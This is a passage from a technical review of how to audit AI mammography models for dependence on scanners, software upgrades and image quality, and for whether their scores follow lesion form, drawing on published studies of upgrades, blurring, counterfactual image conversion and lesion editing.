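The DREAM models are also weaker than current commercial products, so the size of the exposure effect may not carry over to better models. *External Validation of an Ensemble Model for Automated Mammography Interpretation* reports that the ensemble had a sensitivity of only 0.547 and a specificity of 0.697 when other researchers tested it on women at the University of California, Los Angeles.

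### Before and after a software upgrade

An upgrade changes the images while the clinic, the machine and the population of women stay the same. Researchers in Aberdeen came across such a case in Scottish screening data from April 2016 to March 2019. The women were screened on five machines of the same model, the Hologic Selenia Dimensions, and the researchers initially knew of no differences between the machines. They compared the detection model Mia 2.0.1 with the first radiologist to read each examination.

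Innovate UK, a government agency, funded the work through a research centre. Kheiron employees were among the authors. The company supplied the thresholds and ran the software without seeing the outcomes. University researchers evaluated the results on a system the company could not access.

Mia ranked the examinations well, with an AUC of 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 0.96) on the full dataset, counting only cancers that screening had found. But at the intended threshold of 0.1117, taken from an earlier paper by Sharma's team, it flagged nearly half of the women, while the radiologists had recalled 5.0%. The researchers then gave the company 16,204 examinations to set a local threshold, and excluded the ones used for this from a separate test dataset.

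| | Full dataset | Test dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 55,916 | 45,444 |
| Cancers found at screening | 450 | 303 |
| **Intended threshold** | | |
| Recall rate | 47.7% | 48.3% |
| Sensitivity | 97.3% | 98.3% |
| Specificity | 52.7% | 52.1% |
| **Local thresholds** | | |
| Recall rate | not tested | 13.0% |
| Sensitivity | not tested | 91.4% |
| Specificity | not tested | 87.6% |

The reduction from 47.7% to 13.0% given in the paper's discussion compares two different datasets. Within the test dataset, the recall rate fell from 48.3% to 13.0%. The first radiologist's recall rate on that dataset was 5.4%, with a sensitivity of 86.1%.

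The company's first attempt at a local threshold was 0.2938. When the researchers plotted the monthly recall rate at this threshold, they saw sudden jumps on four of the machines, each on a different date. Mia had not changed, but the image headers showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

| Monthly recall rate | Version 1.7 | Version 1.8 |
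|---|---|---|
| Mia | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First radiologist | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

The different upgrade dates are the strongest part of this evidence, because a new guideline or a change in the women invited might raise recalls everywhere at once but would be unlikely to follow the upgrade schedule from machine to machine. The radiologists' sensitivity was 85.4% before the upgrade and 87.9% after it, and their specificity was 95.1% and 95.6%, which is also evidence against a sudden change in the women. Mackenzie and colleagues appear to be describing the same upgrade when they report a fourfold rise in recalls, although the Scottish researchers give the figure as about threefold.

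To keep the recall rate stable, the company had to set a threshold of 0.2712 for version 1.7 and 0.4319 for version 1.8. In log-odds, these are −0.99 and −0.27. If the same share of women exceeded each one, the upgrade raised scores near the threshold by roughly 0.7, which about doubles the odds. In the sample dependence claim, the limit for a scanner effect was 0.1.

In the multi-vendor evaluation, Sharma and colleagues reported a specificity of 89.2% for Mia 2.0 on Hologic images from Leeds. On Hologic images from Scotland, a nearly identical version had a specificity of 52.7%. Kheiron had calibrated Mia on an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia, but nobody had evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions. A test on "Hologic" images therefore doesn't show that an algorithm works on every Hologic machine, and even results from one Hologic model may not hold after its next upgrade.

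This is strong evidence that Mia's scores are sensitive to image processing, but it does not prove that Mia had learned to treat the scanner as a sign of cancer. If version 1.8 sharpened the images, harmless calcifications may have looked more like suspicious ones, and even a model that relied entirely on lesions would have flagged more women. Alternatively, cancers may have been more common among the sharper images in Mia's training data, so that Mia learned to treat sharpness itself as a sign of cancer. The upgrade would then have raised its scores through a shortcut, even if the training data contained no images from version 1.8.

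To decide between these explanations, it would help to know the share of cancers for each scanner and software version in Mia's training data, and what Mia marked in the additional women. If the marks were mostly on benign calcifications, the processing probably changed the apparent form of real findings. If scores rose just as much in breasts with nothing to mark, a shortcut would be more likely.

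Similar shifts also appear when programmes start using a model. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography system in the British health service. After a retrospective study of 115,973 mammograms from five screening services, the researchers ran the system on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care. The distribution of scores had shifted, and the threshold needed recalibration. Differences in the women screened or in the machines can cause such a shift, so the cause is hard to identify without a dated change such as the Scottish upgrade.

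### Exposing the same object again

Researchers can image a phantom as many times as they like. In *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues (2026) used one that imitates a compressed breast 36 mm thick and contains a spiculated mass about 16 mm across. Radiologists at their Swedish hospital considered the mass highly suspicious. The researchers imaged the phantom on a Siemens machine at four tube voltages, six exposure levels and three anode and filter combinations, five times each. Transpara 2.1.0 then scored the lesion on a scale from 1 to 100.

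Very low exposures produced noisy images and low scores. Scores levelled off at higher doses, although some unusual combinations of settings lowered them again. More importantly for an auditor, scores varied even when nothing changed. At the settings the machine would normally choose, five exposures of the same lesion scored between 33 and 56, with a mean of 42 and a standard deviation of 9. Two such exposures would differ by about 10 points on average.

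A single pair of images is therefore weak evidence of a machine's effect. If a woman's lesion scored 42 on one scanner and 52 on another, the difference could be ordinary variation between exposures. An average over many pairs is much more reliable. If the score for each image had a standard deviation of 9, the mean difference over 100 pairs would have a standard error of about 1.3 points.

The experiment used one phantom with one lesion, and a plastic breast may be unlike anything in Transpara's training data. Alström and colleagues also left the image processing unchanged, so their results cannot be compared directly with those from the Scottish upgrade.

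Surgically removed breasts would be more realistic. In *A systematic approach to study the effects of acquisition parameters*, Hernández, Pakarinen and colleagues (2025) plan to collect tissue from up to 100 patients with breast cancer and 100 without, all of whom need the surgery anyway. The team plans to image each specimen on two machines with many combinations of voltage, exposure, compression and thickness, keep the raw and processed images, and run openly available cancer detection models on them. The protocol contains no results, but this design would hold the tissue and the disease constant across two real machines. Its main weakness is that a removed breast compresses differently and lacks the surrounding body.

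### Degrading an image on purpose

Software can also imitate a fault in an existing mammogram, which leaves the woman, the lesion and the positioning unchanged. *Mammographic image quality impacts performance of AI more than radiologists* (AuntMinnieEurope, 2025) describes a test of this kind, which Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center presented at a conference that year. Her team took 80 screening mammograms, of which 40 showed cancer, 20 showed benign lesions and 20 were normal. They simulated five faults: poor resolution, random noise, correlated noise, too much contrast and too little contrast. They made two versions of each fault, one at the lowest quality that radiologists would accept and one that radiologists would reject. Two commercial AI systems and thirteen radiologists from five countries assessed the images.

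| | Radiologists | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, reference images | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| AUC, acceptable quality | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| AUC, unacceptable quality | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Same recall decision, acceptable quality | 83% | 75% | 80% |
| Same recall decision, unacceptable quality | 82% | 68% | 78% |

Both systems lost accuracy on images that radiologists still considered acceptable, so the clinic would not have caught the problem by checking image quality by eye. System B was still more accurate on the worst images than the radiologists were on images of any quality.

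The difference in recall decisions between AI and radiologists was statistically significant only for system A on unacceptable images. But the comparison probably favors the AI systems, because radiologists do not always reach the same decision when they read the same image twice, so some of their changes had nothing to do with the fault. Software normally gives identical files the same score, in which case every changed decision comes from the change in the image.

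Simulated faults test less than a real change of scanner does. They make images worse, whereas upgrades are usually meant to make them better, and the Scottish recall rate tripled after what the researchers call enhancements. An auditor who uses this method should therefore also test sharper and less noisy images. A real change of scanner also alters sharpness, noise and contrast together, in ways that depend on the tissue, and a filter applied evenly to the whole image may not reproduce this.

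### Converting an image to another scanner's appearance

A more ambitious method trains a program on images from several scanners and then asks it how a given mammogram would have looked on a different one. The result is a scanner counterfactual. The main work on mammograms comes from Imperial College London, where Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, used a type of network called a hierarchical variational autoencoder. It converts a mammogram *x* from scanner A to scanner B in three steps:

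1. Infer what is particular to this image. An encoder turns the mammogram into a set of numbers, *z*, which should describe the breast. From *z* and the label "scanner A", a decoder predicts each pixel as a mean *μ*(*z*, A) with a spread *σ*(*z*, A). The part of the image that the prediction missed is *ε* = (*x* − *μ*(*z*, A)) / *σ*(*z*, A).
2. Change the scanner label from A to B, and leave *z* and *ε* as they are.
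3. Regenerate the image with the new label: *x*′ = *μ*(*z*, B) + *σ*(*z*, B) × *ε*.

Suppose a pixel from scanner A has a value of 0.62. The decoder predicts 0.60 for scanner A and 0.70 for scanner B, with a spread of 0.10 for both. The actual value is 0.02 above the prediction for scanner A, or 0.2 spreads, so the converted pixel is 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.72.

Roschewitz and colleagues kept the spread constant, which reduces the formula to *x*′ = *x* + *μ*(*z*, B) − *μ*(*z*, A). The converted image is the original plus the difference between the decoder's predictions for the two scanners. Any fine detail the decoder cannot reproduce, such as a calcification, therefore passes into the new image unchanged. Because the detail keeps the sharpness of the old scanner, a test on that image would understate the effect of the new scanner.

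The team trained the program on EMBED, the Emory University dataset, using images from five scanner models. About 90% of the dataset came from a single model, the Selenia Dimensions. To check the conversions, the researchers used a classifier they had trained on real images to recognise scanners. It classified the converted mammograms as coming from the intended scanner 77% of the time, up from 49% after the program's first pass through the data. Additional training against a classifier raised the figure to 96%, but this training rewards the program for fooling a classifier, so the improvement may partly come from changes that only a classifier would detect.

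Roschewitz and colleagues used the converted images to train better models, and the images helped. They used contrastive learning, in which a network learns to give two versions of the same image similar features and different images different features. The two versions usually differ by simple changes such as cropping or altered brightness. Roschewitz and colleagues instead paired each real mammogram with a version converted to a randomly chosen scanner, which encourages the network to learn features that don't depend on the scanner. They then trained classifiers on these features to estimate breast density.

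With about 2,200 labelled images, pairing images of the same breast raised the AUC by about 3 percentage points on one rare scanner model, 1.3 on another and 0.7 on a third. On a Vietnamese dataset with unfamiliar machines, the gain was 4 to 6 points with at most 1,121 labelled images. The gains mostly disappeared when labels were plentiful. Adding the same converted images without pairing them helped much less consistently, so the benefit came mainly from the pairing.

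Training on pairs also removed some information about the scanner from the features. A simple classifier identified the scanner with 85% accuracy from the ordinary features and 68% accuracy from the features trained on pairs. Guessing among the five scanners would give 20%, so much of the information remained.

None of these results concern cancer detection. The images were only 224 by 192 pixels. A Hologic detector measures about 29 by 23 cm, so if the whole image were shrunk to fit those pixel dimensions, each pixel would cover more than a millimetre. Many suspicious calcifications are smaller than that, and the fine lines of a spiculated margin would blur. Two authors, Galvin Khara and Ben Glocker, had positions at Kheiron. The funding came from the European Research Council, the Royal Academy of Engineering through a post linked to Kheiron, a Google fellowship and an Imperial College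 scholarship.

### Do converted images predict real changes?

In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), the same group later tested whether converted images can predict how a model's performance changes on a real machine. They trained nine density classifiers on Selenia Dimensions images alone, then measured how the AUC changed on real images from three other scanners, with the images matched for breast density. They compared these changes with those on converted images and on images altered by five simple distortions, such as blur and higher contrast.

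The converted images gave the right direction of change in 96% of the 27 combinations of classifier and scanner, and the correlation with the real changes was 0.69. Getting the direction right is not very demanding if performance nearly always falls on a new scanner. The average error in the predicted change is more informative:

| Real scanner | Error with converted images | Error with simple distortions |
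|---|---|---|
| Senograph 2000D | 0.031 | 0.033 to 0.040 |
| Lorad Selenia | 0.007 | 0.004 to 0.006 |
| Clearview CSm | 0.003 | 0.013 to 0.019 |

Conversion was clearly better than a simple distortion for only one of the three scanners. For the Senograph 2000D, it was hardly better and substantially underestimated the loss, so a clinic that relied on it would have overestimated the model's performance on that machine.

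The method also needs images from the target scanner to train the conversion program, though these images need no diagnoses, so it can't predict the effect of a machine or software version that has just come out. Public bodies in Britain and the European Union funded much of the work, along with the Royal Academy of Engineering post. Glocker also works part-time for the company DeepHealth, and Moritz Stammel works for the company QuantCo.

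### What to check before using converted images

Above all, the conversion must preserve the lesion. If it smooths away a spiculated margin, the model's score will fall, and the auditor will wrongly attribute the drop to the scanner. The 77% figure doesn't rule this out, because a converted image can look exactly like one from the target scanner even if the conversion has erased the cancer.

Measures of average pixel error are no better. Roschewitz and colleagues converted images to another scanner's style and back, and the results differed little from the originals. But a mass 15 mm across covers only about 0.3% of an image at their resolution, so erasing it would barely affect the average.

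Radiologists can check whether the conversion preserved the lesion. They would read original and converted images in random order, without knowing which is which, mark any lesion, and describe its shape, margin or calcifications. They should also read some of the originals twice, since radiologists often disagree with their own earlier readings. The conversion has preserved the lesion if the descriptions of the converted and original images differ no more than two readings of the same original do. The lesion need not look identical, because a real change of scanner would also affect its sharpness a little. The auditor should report every image that fails this check, since quietly dropping the failures would remove mostly faint lesions, for which a scanner effect matters most.

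Images of healthy breasts need the same check, because a conversion can add features as well as remove them. The program learns whatever distinguishes one scanner's images from another's, including differences between the women. In the Imperial team's chest X-ray data, some images from only one of the two scanners had text printed on them, and the program learned to remove the text when it converted images to the other scanner. Similarly, if the women examined on scanner B have denser breasts or more cancers, the program may make a breast denser or add something like a lesion when it converts an image to scanner B.

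Once the images pass, the auditor can calculate the scanner effect. For *n* images with original scores *s* and converted scores *s*′, it is

scanner effect = (1/*n*) × Σ [log(*s*′/(1 − *s*′)) − log(*s*/(1 − *s*))].

For instance, a rise in score from 0.20 to 0.30 is an increase of 0.54 in log-odds. The auditor should calculate the effect separately for women with and without cancer, and convert images in both directions. If the conversion is sound, going from A to B and from B to A should have opposite effects of about the same size. Suppose the first raises scores by 0.5 and the second raises them by 0.3. Then artefacts from the conversion probably add about 0.4 each time, and the scanner effect is only about 0.1.

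Even when the conversion is sound, a change in score doesn't show whether the model learned a shortcut or is just sensitive to the scanner. With several scanners, an auditor who knows the training data can look for a pattern in the changes. If the model learned to use the scanner as a clue, scores should rise most when images are converted to resemble those from the scanners with the largest share of cancers in training. If the model is just unused to certain images, scores should change most for the kinds of images that were rare or unusual in training.

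The most convincing check would be to reproduce a change that has already happened, and the Scottish data would suit this well. Researchers could train a conversion program on healthy women's images from software versions 1.7 and 1.8, convert a fresh set of version 1.7 images, and run Mia on them at the threshold of 0.2938. If about 30% of the converted examinations exceeded the threshold, compared with about 10% of the originals, the method would have predicted the upgrade's real effect on Mia's cancer scores.

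## Testing whether the score comes from the lesion and follows its form

A model whose scores hardly change between scanners may still not be detecting lesions. It could, for example, give dense breasts higher scores on every machine. An auditor therefore has to test separately whether the score depends on what the image shows at the lesion and whether it depends on the lesion's form, such as the margin of a mass or the shape of calcifications.

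A model's score can depend on the lesion without depending on the lesion's morphology. Suppose a model gives a high score to any bright patch about 1 cm across. Erasing a cancer of that size would lower the score, but replacing it with a smooth, round cyst of the same size and brightness would not. The model would flag many women with harmless cysts.

A lesion's location is hard to define because the margin of a mass often extends beyond the marked region. *IAIA-BL* (2021), a study of a model that classifies masses, describes a preliminary experiment in which a network distinguished spiculated margins from all others on digitised film. The AUC was 0.80 when the images included 100 extra pixels on each side of the marked box, but only 0.64 when they stopped at the box. An auditor who treats everything outside a tight box as surrounding tissue would therefore exclude part of the lesion's form.

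Tissue just outside a lesion can also carry information. In breast pathology, *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026) compared tissue inside marked lesions with a ring up to 0.5 mm away and with tissue more than 2 mm from any marked lesion. The ring distinguished diagnoses better than the distant tissue in seven of nine comparisons, but never as well as the lesion itself. For usual and atypical ductal hyperplasia, two kinds of overgrowth in the ducts, the AUC was 0.77 inside the lesion and 0.68 in the ring. These results are exploratory because some of the rings may have contained unmarked lesion. In a mammogram, it makes sense to report results for a strip of a few millimetres around the lesion separately from those for the rest of the breast.

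### Blurring inside and outside the marked region

An auditor can test which part of an image the score depends on by removing information from one part and measuring how the score changes. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, New York University, 2020) reports the most detailed test of this kind on mammograms, comparing neural networks with radiologists. The networks were developed using a collection of 229,426 screening examinations, and the comparison used 720 examinations, which included 62 breasts with cancer.

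The team blurred the images with a filter that keeps broad patterns and fades fine detail. It multiplies the contrast of each pattern by exp(−*D*²/2*D*₀²), where *D* is the number of times the pattern repeats per millimetre and *D*₀ is a chosen cut-off. With a cut-off of 1 per millimetre, a pattern that repeats every 2 mm keeps 88% of its contrast, one that repeats every 1 mm keeps 61%, and one that repeats every 0.5 mm keeps 14%. The team tested nine levels, from no blur to a cut-off of 0.25 per millimetre.

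Ten radiologists read all 720 examinations and decided whether each breast contained cancer. Each radiologist saw an examination only once, at a randomly chosen level of blur, so that an earlier reading could not influence a later one. Five networks of the same design, trained from different starting weights, scored every examination at every level of blur. The team repeated the analysis with a second network design and reached the same conclusions.

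To separate the effect of blur from other influences, Makino and colleagues modelled the log-odds of a positive reading as a sum of four terms:

log-odds = *b* + *μ* + *γ* + *ν*

Here *b* depends on the type of lesion, *μ* on the examination and *ν* on the reader. The term of interest is *γ*, the effect of a given level of blur on a given type of lesion. They also used the KS statistic to measure how well the readings separated cancers from non-cancers.

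For the location test, seven radiologists marked suspicious regions on 120 of the examinations. In breasts that they judged malignant, they drew at most three boxes per view, each about 250 by 250 pixels. The team then blurred only the inside of the boxes, only the outside, or the whole image. Soft-tissue lesions here include masses, asymmetries and architectural distortions.

| | Calcifications | Soft-tissue lesions |
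|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, whole image blurred | Less confident, worse separation | Almost no change |
| Networks trained on sharp images, whole image blurred | Less confident, worse separation | Less confident, worse separation |
| Networks trained and tested on blurred images | Still worse, especially with strong blur | Separation about as good as on sharp images |
| Networks trained on sharp images, blur inside the boxes | As harmful as blurring the whole image when mild, but no further loss beyond a certain level | Small loss of separation |
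| Networks trained on sharp images, blur outside the boxes | Separation kept falling with strong blur | About as harmful as blurring the whole image |

For calcifications, the results mostly fit a model that uses the lesion. Blur can erase specks this small, and mild blur inside the boxes did about as much harm as mild blur everywhere. The results for soft-tissue lesions are harder to explain, because the networks lost accuracy when blur removed fine detail that the radiologists did not need, and most of the loss came from blurring outside the regions the radiologists had marked.

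When the team combined calcifications and soft-tissue lesions, radiologists and networks seemed about equally sensitive to blur. An auditor should therefore report results for each lesion type separately.

### Whether the fine detail was spurious

In the 2020 version of the study, Makino and colleagues called the fine detail in soft-tissue lesions spurious. They reasoned that radiologists did well without it, so more robust signs must exist. But the fact that radiologists can recognise the lesions another way doesn't show that the detail the networks use is spurious.

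They suspected that the networks relied on the borders of lesions, while the radiologists relied more on the bright interior, which survives blurring. Radiologists use the margin of a mass to judge whether it is malignant, so a network that did the same would be using real morphology rather than a shortcut. It would still be vulnerable in dense breasts, where borders are often hidden.

The border explanation does not fit the location results well. If the images were at full resolution, with typical pixels of 0.07 to 0.1 mm, the boxes were about 18 to 25 mm wide. Boxes that size would have contained the whole border of most small masses, so blurring inside them should have caused much of the harm. The explanation could still hold for large masses, long spicules and lesions that a radiologist marked in the wrong place.

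A more likely explanation is that the blurred images were unfamiliar to the networks. For soft-tissue lesions, networks trained on blurred images separated cancers from non-cancers about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp ones. Blurring had therefore removed little that they needed, and most of the drop in performance came from the mismatch between training and test images. The location test used only networks trained on sharp images. The boxes cover a few per cent of a mammogram, so blurring everything outside them produces an image almost as unfamiliar as blurring the whole mammogram, and would lower performance about as much even if the surrounding tissue contained no useful information.

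The radiologists' annotations could also have contributed, because they drew boxes only in breasts they judged malignant. If the analysis included breasts without boxes, blurring outside the boxes would have blurred those images completely, and blurring inside them would have left those images unchanged.

The finding that blur did not affect radiologists is less precise than it looks because only 30 of the cases were malignant soft-tissue lesions. With ten radiologists and nine levels of blur, these lesions received about 33 readings per level, so a 10-percentage-point fall in sensitivity at one level would be hard to distinguish from chance. The lack of change across all the levels is more convincing. *How does image quality affect radiologists’ perceived ability for image interpretation* also found that poor resolution and noise affected radiologists more on calcifications than on soft-tissue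 cases, though it measured how well they thought they could read the images rather than their actual performance.

Fine detail away from a visible lesion may also be a sign of disease. In *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, Raat and Evans (2023) did roughly the opposite of the New York experiment. They removed broad patterns, kept fine detail, and showed the results to 34 radiologists. The weakest and second strongest of the four filters improved the detection of abnormality in mammograms taken two to three years before a cancer diagnosis, when there was no visible lesion. The other two lowered overall performance. Because the effect did not follow the strength of the filter, the result needs repeating.

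The label "spurious" therefore goes beyond the evidence. In the journal version, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) dropped it and concluded only that networks and radiologists use different features for soft-tissue lesions. They called the comparison for calcifications inconclusive. To rule out that the blur was too slight for people to see, they noted that radiologists can see blur from about 0.4 mm and that their conclusions hold without the three blur levels below this.

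The result still matters for scanner dependence, because image processing changes fine detail most. A network that depends on a particular level of sharpness will probably give different scores after an upgrade, whether or not the detail comes from a lesion. No one seems to have published a repeat of the inside-and-outside comparison on newer detection models. Verboom's team tested two commercial systems and found that poor image quality lowered the AUC of both but not that of radiologists, which is consistent with a dependence on fine detail. But the team degraded whole images, so the test cannot show whether the detail that mattered was inside or outside the lesion.

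An auditor can improve on the New York design by blurring equal areas in two copies of an image. In the first copy, the blur would cover the lesion and the strip around it. In the second, the same blur would cover a healthy region of the same shape. Both copies would then differ from the model's training images by about the same amount, so a larger fall in score for the first would be evidence that the score depends on the lesion.

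### Erasing the lesion

Blurring removes only part of the information in a region. A more direct test replaces the lesion with healthy tissue, producing a counterfactual image of the same breast. *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (Garcia, Mourão et al., 2026) describes a way to do this, using VinDr-Mammo, a public collection of 20,000 mammograms.

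Their method starts with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into images. The researchers add random noise to healthy mammograms in up to 1,000 steps and train the network to predict the noise at each step. Removing the predicted noise step by step then turns pure noise into a plausible healthy mammogram.

To erase a lesion, the program fills the marked box with noise and removes the noise in 500 steps. At each step, it restores the original image outside the box, with a matching amount of noise, so that the new tissue has to fit its surroundings:

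*x*<sub>*t*−1</sub> = *M* × (original image with noise) + (1 − *M*) × (newly generated image)

*M* is 1 outside the box and 0 inside it. When *t* reaches the end, the noise is gone and the box contains new tissue.

Garcia and colleagues asked a radiologist with more than 35 years of experience to rate 70 edited and 30 real healthy mammograms on a five-point scale, without knowing which were which. Both groups mostly scored 2 or 3 for realism, and the marked regions mostly scored 3 or 4 for looking healthy. The edited images scored slightly lower on both measures. The low realism scores for real images partly reflect the dataset, which the radiologist criticised for low contrast and cropped breasts. This makes the comparison a weaker test of the edits, because an edit is harder to notice when real images also look unrealistic.

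Six other radiologists rated 100 edited images, with two or three ratings for each. Images with larger erased regions received lower ratings. An auditor who kept only convincing edits would therefore exclude many large lesions, and should report how many images failed and how big their lesions were.

The purpose of the study was to improve training. The researchers added 1,410 edited images to the training set as healthy examples and compared four types of model with and without them:

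| Model | AUC without edited images | AUC with | Sensitivity at 80% specificity without | Sensitivity with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.803 | 0.802 | 65.9% | 66.5% |
| ViT | 0.778 | 0.784 | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| Mammo-CLIP | 0.846 | 0.848 | 73.7% | 74.7% |
| FPN-MIL | 0.841 | 0.840 | 73.2% | 74.5% |

The gains are small enough to come from chance differences between training runs. At its ordinary threshold, ConvNeXt's sensitivity rose more, from 63.5% to 68.1%, but its specificity fell from 82.6% to 78.2%, so most of the rise in sensitivity came from flagging more images.

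Garcia and colleagues did not compare a model's scores on each original with its scores on the edited version. They argue that such a comparison is weak evidence of what a classifier has learned. Their study therefore provides a tool for testing whether a model depends on lesions, but no evidence that any of the four models does. Their caution is reasonable for a simple before-and-after comparison, because the edit itself can change the score, but suitable controls make the comparison much more informative.

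### Why the test needs sham edits

An edited image differs from the original in more than the lesion. The Lisbon team shrank the mammograms to fit 512 by 512 pixels before editing, then enlarged the results to 1520 by 912. The long side therefore lost about two-thirds of its resolution, and the whole breast would be blurrier than in the original if the auditor used the enlarged image directly. Pasting only the edited box back into the original would keep the rest sharp, but the box would be smoother than the tissue around it.

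Training on edited images can also make a later erasure test misleading. All 1,410 edited images were labeled healthy, so a model could learn to treat traces of editing as a sign of health. Tests on real images would not reveal this, because those images have no such traces. But if an auditor erased lesions with the same program, the model's scores would fall even if it ignored the lesions. An auditor should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model on edited images and, if so, use a different editing program.

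The main safeguard is a sham edit, in which the same program replaces a region of healthy tissue with other healthy tissue. Suppose the original image scores 1.5 in log-odds. Erasing the lesion lowers the score to −2.5, an apparent lesion effect of 4.0. Replacing a healthy region of the same size and shape lowers it to 1.1, so 0.4 of the fall probably comes from the editing itself. The corrected lesion effect is then 3.6, the difference between the scores of the two edited images.

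The sham region has to be about as difficult to edit as the lesion. Most of the breast may be smooth fat, which is easy to reproduce, while many lesions lie in complex glandular tissue. A sham edit in fat would leave fewer traces and make the lesion effect look too large. A better control is the average change in score from editing several regions with similar density and distance from the skin.

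Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, applied this kind of control to 15 classifiers trained on digitised film. For each malignant lesion, he filled in the lesion and a 5 mm strip around it from the surrounding tissue and measured how far the score fell. He then subtracted the average fall from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The analysis covered 1,276 images.

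The corrected fall was 0.34 log-odds smaller in dense breasts (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.52), and 0.24 smaller (0.02 to 0.46) after adjustment for lesion type, lesion size and other factors. The classifiers may depend less on the lesion in dense breasts, where it is harder to see. Or the fall may be smaller because tissue filled in from a dense breast is itself white and still looks somewhat like a lesion. The classifiers distinguished malignant from benign lesions, which is an easier starting point than screening because a radiologist had already found a lesion in every image.

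An edit to an image can remove more than intended. Doctors treat pneumothorax, air that has leaked around a lung, with a chest drain, so the two often appear together in chest X-rays. A program told to remove the pneumothorax may therefore remove the drain as well. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by marking one region that the program must edit and another that it must leave alone. The researchers then showed that a classifier still reported pneumothorax when only the drain remained. Likewise, a COVID-19 classifier still gave positive results after they removed the disease but kept the markers that distinguished one hospital's images from another's.

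A score that doesn't change after an edit is often easier to interpret than one that falls. If the score stays high after the lesion is convincingly erased, the lesion cannot have been essential to it. The model might still be using legitimate evidence, such as a second lesion or distortion outside the edited region, so the auditor has to check for these before concluding that it uses a shortcut.

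The same problem could affect scanner tests in mammography. If most of the healthy images used to train the editing program came from one scanner, the tissue it generates might have that scanner's noise and sharpness. Erasing a lesion from another scanner's image would then also make that part of the image look as if it came from the first scanner. Training a separate program for each scanner would reduce this risk.

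Another useful check is to run an image through the editing program without asking for any change. *PRISM* (2025) reports such a check for a medical image editor and found that a classifier's outputs hardly changed. This result rules out large effects from the program's encoding and decoding, but not effects from traces at the border of an edited region, so the check cannot replace sham edits.

The opposite breast is an imperfect source of healthy tissue because the two breasts do not match pixel for pixel, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bilateral Asymmetry Guided Counterfactual Generating Network for Mammogram Classification*. To improve classification, they instead removed the lesion from a network's internal features, using the features of the other breast as a guide. This method needs access to the network's internals, so it is unsuitable for auditing a closed commercial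 product.

The auditor also has to know how the product combines its images into a score. If the product reports the score of the most suspicious finding, erasing a cancer may leave the score unchanged because another finding takes its place. Erasing a lesion from only one projection may have little effect because the lesion remains in the other. The auditor should erase it from both projections and record any other findings in the examination.

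### Inserting and reshaping lesions

Erasing a lesion can show that the score depends on the lesion, but not that it depends on the lesion's form. To test for that, the auditor has to compare lesions that differ only in form, such as a smooth mass and a spiculated mass with the same size, density and position in the same breast. The form effect is the difference between their average scores, in log-odds.

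This comparison makes sham edits largely unnecessary. If the auditor inserts both masses in the same way, most of the editing traces should cancel out. Such a comparison is rarely possible with real lesions, because malignant and benign masses occur in different women and tend to differ in size and brightness as well as margin.

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have produced two datasets of simulated mammograms with controlled lesions. Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2023) describe one of them, M-SYNTH, in *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography*. They built 1,200 digital breasts of four densities, inserted a mass in half of them, and simulated X-rays passing through each breast to a detector modelled on a Siemens machine. The masses had a radius of 5, 7 or 9 mm and were 1.0, 1.06 or 1.1 times as dense as glandular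 tissue.

Networks trained on these images detected larger and denser masses more easily, and generally did worst in dense breasts. A network trained on 410 real mammograms did worse overall but showed similar trends. An auditor would expect these trends from a model that responds to the lesion, but they provide little evidence about morphology. All the masses were spiculated and the other images had no mass, so a network could have succeeded by detecting any bright lump.

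Wiedeman, Sarmakeeva and colleagues (2025) built the newer dataset, T-SYNTH, using a model of tumour growth in which tumours spread more easily into soft tissue than stiff tissue. The dataset has 4,500 images with a lesion and 4,500 without. According to the paper, each set of 150 images with a lesion and 150 without includes 300 distinct breasts, so the two groups appear to show different breasts. Testing whether a model depends on the lesion would work better if the same breasts appeared in both groups, which the simulation should be able to produce.

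The FDA's software can also vary the margin. *A Virtual Imaging Framework for Three-Dimensional Quantitative Optoacoustic Tomography* (2025), a study of a different imaging method, used it to create malignant tumours, fibroadenomas (common benign masses) and cysts. The study set one of the parameters that control the surface to 0.31 for malignant tumours, 0.2 for fibroadenomas and 0.03 for cysts. An auditor could vary such parameters gradually, keeping size and density fixed, and check whether the score rises as the margin becomes more irregular.

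Simulated breasts are seriously limited for this purpose because a commercial model has learned from real mammograms with a manufacturer's processing, and it may respond unusually to simulated ones for reasons unrelated to the lesion. Inserting lesions into real mammograms keeps the woman's own tissue and the scanner's noise.

*An automated toolbox for microcalcification cluster modeling for mammographic imaging* (Van Camp, Punter and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool suited to this test for calcifications. It lets users set the number, size and shape of the specks, or generate a cluster of a given BI-RADS type. One example shows two clusters at the same place in the same breast, one with the typically benign form called milk of calcium and the other with the suspicious form called coarse heterogeneous.

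Two radiologists rated 40 real clusters and 40 simulated ones. They clearly distinguished the simulated benign clusters from the simulated malignant ones, and neither radiologist's realism ratings differed significantly between real and simulated clusters. With so few clusters and readers, the test could have missed moderate differences. The malignant clusters also had more specks (18 to 35, compared with 8 to 25), so the test did not isolate form. An auditor would have to hold the number of specks constant, which the toolbox allows. In one illustration, four clusters have the same size and 20 specks each, but the specks range from regular spheres to irregular fragments.

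Another approach is to transplant lesions from other women's images. *Predicting the quality of digital mammography* describes how to do this with real calcifications about 0.2 mm across. The method changes each pixel of the raw image from *I*₀ to

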